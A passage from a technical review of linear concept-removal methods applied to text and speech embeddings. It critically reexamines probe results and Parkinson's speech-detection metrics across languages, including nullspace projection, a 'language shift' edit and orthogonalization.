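Kumar and colleagues looked for this failure in text classifiers they had trained on examples with only one value of the unwanted property, so that the classifiers couldn't learn to use it. A good edit should not have affected these classifiers' performance. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, nullspace projection eventually reduced their accuracy to chance whenever the property and the task were associated. On two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

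Stopping the removal early doesn't reliably help. In an artificial task with a strong association, when accuracy began to drop, changing the unwanted property shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before the edit.

The same check would work for speech. Researchers can train a disease detector on patients and healthy speakers of a single language, so it can't learn language as a shortcut, and then apply the edit. If the detector's accuracy on new speakers of that language falls, and readjusting its threshold doesn't help, the edit has damaged disease information.

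*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents a method meant to avoid such damage while keeping linear guardedness, which the paper says earlier attempts sacrificed.

### Present in the embedding, used by the system

BERT encodes phrase boundaries but apparently doesn't use them to predict words. A linear probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information very slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and how much removal harmed word prediction, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

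*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) points out that when researchers test what a model uses, the model stays fixed and cannot relearn the property. They should therefore check the edit with frozen probes, and use retrained probes only when testing whether the information is gone.

Checking whether performance falls after a removal is not enough to tell whether the network uses the target information. *Refit the Probe* deleted a single probe direction from networks trained on formal tasks. In a bracket-matching task, the network lost almost a third of its accuracy, but a retrained probe did as well as before. The network depended on that direction, although deleting it had not removed the target information. In the parity task, the network and the retrained probe both kept working, so the network could still have been using the information in another form.

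Later layers can also rebuild information that an edit removed from an earlier layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed basic part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, newly trained probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. An edit to a speech model's middle layer therefore needs a test on the final embedding as well.

In *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*, Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023) used nullspace projection to remove language information from mBERT and XLM-R, two text models that predict missing words in about 100 languages. In XLM-R, a language classifier fell to chance only after around 32 rounds, and by then the model's predictions were gibberish. They stopped after four rounds for ordinary text and 16 for mixed-language text, which kept word prediction acceptable, and acknowledged that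 some language information remained.

With two languages, each round deletes one direction, so 32 rounds delete at most 32 of 768 directions. In Elazar and colleagues' experiments, deleting 36 random directions lowered BERT's score by only a quarter of a point. The number of deleted directions alone is therefore unlikely to explain XLM-R's collapse. The collapse could come from losing language information or from deleting high-variance directions.

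Srinivasan and colleagues have better evidence that the models use information about language. They pushed the internal vector for a missing word towards another language, for example from English towards Spanish. In mBERT, the Spanish translation of the missing word became more likely in 98% of tests. Random Spanish words became more likely almost as often, so the push changed the language of the prediction without translating the word. The likelihood of words from a third language changed little.

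*Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection* (August 2026) measured how reliably a probe identified each of 23 languages, 22 Indian languages and English, and how well a classifier using the same embeddings distinguished spontaneous from read speech in each. With wav2vec 2.0, the classifier tended to be less accurate for languages the probe identified more reliably ($r=-0.62$, $p=0.0015$). The study did not remove language information from the embeddings.

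They found no significant correlation for Whisper ($r=-0.37$), BEATs ($-0.36$) or Vaani ($-0.15$), and the result for a fifth encoder, AST, depended on outliers. The paper concludes that spontaneity detection in Whisper and Vaani is decoupled from language. That conclusion is too strong for Whisper, because with 23 points, an approximate 95% interval for its correlation runs from −0.68 to 0.05, which includes the value for wav2vec 2.0. Even a clear correlation wouldn't show that language information caused the errors, because recordings in some languages may be noisier or more distinctive.

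### Traces of a forgotten language

A speech model can lose all its skill in a language and still retain something of it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognisers on one language, then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted into a new language community. In one version, the model learned German and then French.

To track the encoder's German, the researchers connected the changing encoder to the decoder from before the switch. Within 4,000 training steps, the decoder's accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%. It scored 25.4% with the encoder's output shuffled, so it was using almost no information from the audio. But this is a version of the frozen-probe test, so the old decoder's failure doesn't show that the encoder had lost the information.

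Other tests showed that the adopted model retained some German. New linear probes recognised German speech sounds better from its early layers than from those of a model trained only on French. It also relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model and 12.8% fewer than a model switched from English to French. Swapping its earliest layers with those of a French-only model reduced this advantage the most.

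Plantinga and colleagues examined what the model had retained about German sounds. They did not test whether a probe could identify a recording's language, so their results are not direct evidence about removing language identity. They do show that failure on a downstream task proves little about what remains inside a model. After adversarial training, a similar relearning test could supplement a language probe. Researchers would fine-tune the edited model to identify languages and compare how quickly it learns with the learning speed of a model that had never learned the task.

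### When the downstream system improves

Punglia and colleagues show that an apparent improvement can come from a change in the task. They edited Qwen2.5 while it solved mathematics problems in eleven languages, weakening language-related directions in the middle layers and strengthening them in the upper layers. The table shows two of the 37 versions of the edit, the one with the most correct answers and the one with the most answers that were both correct and in the requested language.

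| Edit | Correct | In the requested language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The ten-direction edit raised accuracy by 3 points, but nearly a fifth of the answers were no longer in the requested language. The researchers saw a similar effect without any edit when they left each problem in its own language but gave the worked examples and answer cue in Chinese. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points, and the share of answers in the requested language fell by 95 points.

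Answer length may also have contributed. Without an edit, 79% of the Telugu answers reached the length limit, so switching to a language that needs fewer tokens could have helped the model finish. The one-direction edit looks better, but Punglia and colleagues chose it using the same problems they report its score on, and they say it needs to be confirmed on new ones.

If most test speakers are healthy, a disease detector's accuracy could similarly rise because it flags fewer people. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each language would reveal this.

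An improvement can also come from other changes made alongside the removal. Shangguan and colleagues lowered the equal error rate in speaker verification to 0.91%, from 3.07% for the official baseline of the competition they entered. Their own system without an adversary already scored 1.25%, so most of the improvement came from other changes, and only the remaining 0.34 percentage points could come from removing language.

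Breaking the errors down by language helps to identify the cause of any improvement. If removal helps by making speakers easier to match across languages, errors should fall most when the true speaker changes language, and only slightly when every comparison is within one language. In the test by Hosseini-Kivanani described earlier, errors fell even when the true speaker kept to one language, so the deleted directions may have contained other unhelpful variation, such as differences in recording conditions.

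An improvement in performance after the edit is good evidence that the system had relied on language if the improvement is concentrated in trials where language could mislead the system, and if deleting random or high-variance directions doesn't have the same effect. The improvement doesn't show that the edit removed all the language information, since weakening one misleading direction may be enough to help. A lack of improvement doesn't show that removal failed either, because a system that never used language wouldn't benefit from its removal.

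## A worked case: language in Parkinson's speech

Two papers from 2026 applied the same edit, called the language shift, to recordings of Parkinson's patients in Czech, German and Spanish, and got conflicting results. In March, Hernandez and colleagues introduced the shift and concluded that it effectively removed language-dependent structure. In September, Kim and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method, language orthogonalization, and found that a linear probe could still identify most patients' language after the shift. The papers share two authors, Eunjung Yeo and Kwanghee Choi, and use the same three corpora.

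| Language probe | Before any edit | After the shift | After orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez: trained on healthy speakers, tested on patients (accuracy) | 96% | 34%, 33%, 29% | – |
| Kim: healthy speakers (macro-F1) | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Kim: patients (macro-F1) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

Hernandez and colleagues report three scores after the shift, one for each possible target language. Guessing would give a score of about a third on either measure.

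### Two ways to score one third

Hernandez and colleagues don't say whether they trained the language probe before or after the shift. Either way, we would expect a score near one third even if the embeddings still encoded a lot of language information.

Suppose they trained it before the shift, which makes it a frozen probe. Write a patient's embedding as $\boldsymbol\mu_L+\mathbf d$, where $\boldsymbol\mu_L$ is the average for healthy speakers of the patient's language and $\mathbf d$ is everything that sets this patient apart from them. With target language $T$, the shift gives

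$$(\boldsymbol\mu_L+\mathbf d)-\boldsymbol\mu_L+\boldsymbol\mu_T=\boldsymbol\mu_T+\mathbf d .$$

The probe has learned to label embeddings near $\boldsymbol\mu_T$ as the target language. If the target is Spanish, it labels the Czech and German patients Spanish. The shift doesn't move the Spanish patients' embeddings, so the probe still labels roughly 96% of these patients correctly. Balanced accuracy is then (0 + 0 + 96)/3, or 32%.

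Measured by plain accuracy, a frozen probe would score above 40% with German as the target and about 25% with Czech, matching each language's share of the patients. The three published scores lie within five points of each other, so if the probe was frozen, they are probably balanced scores.

Now suppose they trained the probe after the shift, on the same healthy speakers whose averages the shift had made equal. Its score would then be at chance by construction. A class-balanced logistic regression would give each language a probability of almost exactly one third for every patient, and tiny numerical errors would decide which language got the highest probability. One might expect scores of 34%, 33% and 29% from that too.

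Anyone relying on the result would need to check in the code which embeddings the probe trained on. The probe's probabilities would also show this. A frozen probe would assign high probability to the wrong language for most patients, giving a cross-entropy far above the 1.58 bits of a uniform guess, while a probe retrained on the equalised speakers would score very close to 1.58 bits.

Neither version trains on patients, so neither can learn how patients' embeddings differ between languages after the shift. Those differences can survive an edit fitted only to healthy speakers. Kim and colleagues trained their probes on shifted embeddings and scored patients separately, so they could find what the earlier test missed. Their result of 0.94 is good evidence that the shift leaves most of the language information in patients' embeddings, at least in the ones they used.

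Some of that information may even come from the shift, because sampling error in a language's average moves the embeddings of all its patients in the same way. The Czech average comes from only about 50 healthy speakers.

The 0.76 for healthy speakers is harder to explain. A logistic regression would score at chance if it were trained on exactly the speakers whose averages the shift had equalised, and equalising the averages of all healthy speakers before cross-validation would tend to push the score below chance. The probe must have trained on somewhat different data from those used to compute the averages, perhaps other speakers or another selection of clips. Kim and colleagues explain which healthy speakers they used to fit the shift for disease detection, but not how that choice relates to the language probe's five folds. The score for patients doesn't have this problem, because no patient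 contributed to the averages.

### Could different embeddings explain the conflict?

Hernandez and colleagues used only one task, in which people repeat "pa-ta-ka" as fast as they can. Kim and colleagues also used sustained vowels and sentences read aloud, and averaged their probe scores over all three tasks and five speech models. Sentences contain far more language than repeated syllables, so the extra tasks might seem to explain the higher scores.

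They can't account for much. Macro-F1 never exceeds 1, so an overall average of 0.94 for patients requires an average of at least 0.80 on "pa-ta-ka" (allowing for rounding), even if the probes were perfect on vowels and reading. One of the five models could still have been at chance on that task, but only if the other 14 combinations of model and task averaged about 0.98, as high as before the shift.

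The way Kim and colleagues computed their embeddings may matter more. For each of 25 layers, they took the average and standard deviation of every feature over time, which gives 2,048 numbers per layer. They scaled each layer's vector to length 1, averaged the layers, and then averaged all of a speaker's clips for the task. The standard deviations contain information that a plain average discards, and averaging several clips reduces noise that would obscure the language. A probe trained on a single layer or on single clips might find less information about language.

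The speakers may differ as well. Kim and colleagues had 140 Spanish speakers. Kopar and colleagues describe 100 speakers in the main Spanish corpus and another 40 its makers recorded in noisier conditions, so the 140 probably include both groups. If so, a single Spanish average fits neither recording condition well.

Because of these differences, the shift may have worked better on the embeddings in the March paper. To find out, someone would have to train a new language probe on the shifted embeddings from some of that paper's patients and test it on those from the others.

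### What the shift did for detection

Hernandez and colleagues mainly wanted to build a better disease detector, and the shift had a large effect on detection. They train the detector without patients who speak the target language, so it can learn the shortcut described earlier and treat that language as a sign of health. With HuBERT embeddings and Czech as the target, the shift raised sensitivity, the share of patients the detector flags, from 0.35 to 0.93, but lowered specificity, the share of healthy speakers it clears, from 0.98 to 0.43.

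The last two columns below are calculations from those figures. F1 here is the score for the patient class on a test set with five patients for every healthy speaker, the ratio Kim and colleagues describe for this experiment.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.35 | 0.98 | 66.5% | 0.52 |
| After the shift | 0.93 | 0.43 | 68.0% | 0.91 |
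| Labels everyone a patient | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50.0% | 0.91 |

F1 rose by 0.39 but balanced accuracy by only 1.5 points, mostly because the detector began to flag many more people. With about 50 Czech patients and 50 healthy Czech speakers, each balanced accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so the 1.5-point rise doesn't show that the detector became better at telling the two groups apart.

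Lowering the decision threshold would also have raised sensitivity. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for patients and healthy speakers, lowering the threshold on the unedited embeddings until sensitivity reached 0.93 would have left a specificity of about 0.58, better than the 0.43 after the shift. This estimate is rough because it depends on the original specificity of 0.98, which corresponds to about one mistake in 50 healthy speakers. The shift still has a practical advantage for a team without any patients in the target language, because it needs only healthy speakers, and such a team can't tell how far to lower the threshold.

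The shift probably weakened the shortcut. It helped less in the multilingual setting, where the gains were small but consistent. This would be expected if the training data there included patients from every language, since the target language would no longer predict health. But the shift could weaken the shortcut without removing all the language information.

The improvement also seems to depend on the set-up. For "pa-ta-ka", Kim and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.59 without an edit and 0.68 with the shift. If all the models and languages behaved alike, an F1 of 0.68 on their test sets would imply a sensitivity between 0.52 and 0.62, whatever the specificity. That is far below the sensitivity of 0.93 for HuBERT on Czech, which is one model and one language.

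### A regression with more inputs than speakers

Kim and colleagues found less language information with their probes after orthogonalization than after the shift. But the main detection results for orthogonalization may suffer from the overfitting problem mentioned earlier, because the regression has 256 inputs but is fitted on fewer speakers. If half the speakers in each corpus are healthy, there are 208 healthy speakers, and holding out a fifth of those in the target language leaves between 190 and 198 for the fit.

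Let the rows of $H$ be the embeddings of those speakers and the rows of $G$ their language vectors. After the edit, their embeddings are

$$H'=\alpha\,(GG^\top+\alpha I)^{-1}H .$$

When there are fewer speakers than inputs, $GG^\top$ is normally invertible, so $H'$ approaches zero as the penalty $\alpha$ approaches zero. The main results use $\alpha=0$, where the regression has memorised the individual speakers, and anything it learned about language in general is mixed up with what it memorised about them.

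A small example shows what happens to speakers who were not in the fit. Two healthy speakers have the language vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and one coordinate of their embeddings is 4 for the first speaker and −2 for the second. The regression learns the weights (4, −2, 0) and predicts both values exactly, so both residuals are zero. A third healthy speaker, who was not in the fit, has the language vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a value of 4 in the same coordinate. The regression predicts 2.4, which leaves a residual of 1.6. If every healthy speaker in a detector's training data had a residual of zero, the detector may well classify this person as ill.

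This could explain several findings that Kim and colleagues interpret differently. At $\alpha=0.01$, the typical patient's edited HuBERT embedding lay 7.5 to 10.8 times as far from the centre as the typical healthy speaker's, depending on the task. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the varied ways in which Parkinson's affects speech. But the fit included most of the healthy speakers and none of the patients, so memorisation would produce the same pattern even without any disease. The distances for held-out healthy speakers would show which explanation is right. If those speakers lie close to the centre, the patients' spread reflects something about patients, and if they lie as far out as the patients, it reflects the fit.

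Detection improved steadily as $\alpha$ fell, which the paper takes as a sign that removing more language information helps. But a smaller $\alpha$ also increases memorisation, which makes the detector more likely to flag any new speaker.

The same doubt applies to the decision thresholds. Kim and colleagues chose a threshold on the training data to reach a given sensitivity. After orthogonalization, the sensitivity in the new language was close to the target, for targets from 0.70 to 0.90. With the shift, or with no edit, it fell well short. This is weaker evidence that the detector transfers between languages than it seems, because sensitivity depends only on patients. The regression was fitted without the training or test patients, so memorisation would affect both groups alike. The damage would appear in specificity, because the regression was fitted on the healthy speakers in the training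 data but not on those in the test data.

Memorisation can affect the language probe too. If the probe's healthy speakers were also in the data used for the fit, their score of 0.47 may be misleadingly low. The patients' score of 0.62 is more reliable. It is well above chance, and Kim and colleagues accept that some language information remains. They don't state which value of $\alpha$ they used for these scores.

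Even the fall from 0.94 to 0.62 among patients has two possible causes. The regression may have removed language, or it may have added noise that hides it. A regression with slightly more inputs than speakers makes very unstable predictions for new people. If the language vectors consisted of $p$ independent standard normal numbers, fitting them to $N<p-1$ speakers would add an expected

$$\frac{N}{p-N-1}$$

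times the variance that language can't explain. For 194 speakers and 256 inputs that is about 3.2, so a new person's edited embedding would contain roughly four times as much unexplained variance as it should. Real language vectors have correlated numbers, which could make the effect larger or smaller. Probes for something the edit should spare, such as the speaker's sex, would help here. If they get worse on patients' embeddings as well, much of the apparent removal is probably noise.

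### An F1 that any detector can reach

Kim and colleagues tested on all the patients in the target language but only a fifth of the healthy speakers, since the rest were in the training set. With equal numbers of each to begin with, five sixths of the people in every test are patients. A detector that labels everyone a patient therefore has a precision of 5/6 and finds every patient, for an F1 of

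$$\frac{2\times\frac56\times1}{\frac56+1}=\frac{10}{11}\approx0.91 .$$

The published averages look different beside that figure, which does not appear in the paper.

| Task | No edit | Shift | Orthogonalization | Everyone a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained vowel | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| "Pa-ta-ka" | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Reading | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Orthogonalization beats the shift on all three tasks, and on none of them does it match a detector that ignores the recording. That doesn't prove the detector is useless, because F1 says very little about specificity when patients are so common. For sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the F1 on these test sets is

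$$F_1=\frac{2s}{1+s+0.2\,(1-c)} .$$

The same F1 of 0.90 can come from quite different detectors:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.81 | 83% |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 57% |

A clinic could use the detector in the top row for screening, but the one in the bottom row would send four out of five healthy people for further tests. The middle row is the best guess for "pa-ta-ka", since the sensitivity after orthogonalization was close to the requested 0.90. The same calculation gives a specificity of about 0.39 for vowels. Both estimates are rough because the published scores are averages over models, languages and folds.

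The paper plots sensitivity against specificity for each target language but doesn't list the values. It calls the results after orthogonalization suitable for screening, which it defines as a sensitivity of at least 0.75, with no minimum specificity. A detector that flags everyone would meet that definition. Kim and colleagues do name better specificity as a goal for future work.

The area under the ROC curve would be more informative here, because it doesn't depend on the threshold or on the share of patients. It would also show whether either edit makes the embeddings better than the originals at ranking patients above healthy speakers.

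### Identifying a language from one vowel

Before any edit, the language probe averaged 0.99 for healthy speakers over the three tasks. By the same reasoning as for "pa-ta-ka", it must have averaged at least 0.95 on sustained vowels alone. A held "ah" has no words, no grammar and hardly any rhythm. Vowels do sound slightly different in Czech, German and Spanish, but differences in microphones and rooms more likely explain such a high score, since each language comes from its own corpus. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

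The detection results support the same conclusion. Orthogonalization outperformed the shift by 0.24 in F1 for vowels and by 0.12 for reading. If its benefit came from removing language, the gain should have been larger for reading. Kim and colleagues suggest that the method may depend on the task, but memorisation or differences between corpora could also explain the result. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the two edits remove language.

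### Tests that the existing recordings allow

Both methods fit their corrections to healthy speakers only, which leaves all 208 or so patients available for probing. Researchers could fit the shift to the healthy speakers, train a new language probe on four fifths of the shifted patients and test it on the rest, rotating the groups. Doing this with the embeddings from the March paper would directly test its claim. Testing healthy speakers is harder because the fit and the probe need separate people, and half of the healthy Czech group is only 25 people.

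For orthogonalization, the first step is to shorten the language vector from 256 numbers to 20. That would leave nearly ten healthy speakers for every input, so the regression could no longer memorise them. Researchers could then choose $\alpha$ by how well the regression predicts healthy speakers left out of the fit, which requires no patients in any language. If sensitivity still improves and specificity stays reasonable, memorisation was not the main cause of the gains.

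A team could use the 40 extra Spanish speakers to check whether recording conditions still affect the edited embeddings. The team would fit either edit without these speakers, apply it to their embeddings, and test whether a probe can separate them from the other Spanish speakers. If it can, the edited embeddings still reflect something other than language, such as the room or differences between the individual speakers.

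Outsiders can't easily run these experiments. Both teams got the corpora through OneVoice-MSD-2026, a special session on motor speech disorders, whose organisers require participants to delete the recordings after submitting their papers. Anyone else needs permission from the owner of each of the three datasets.
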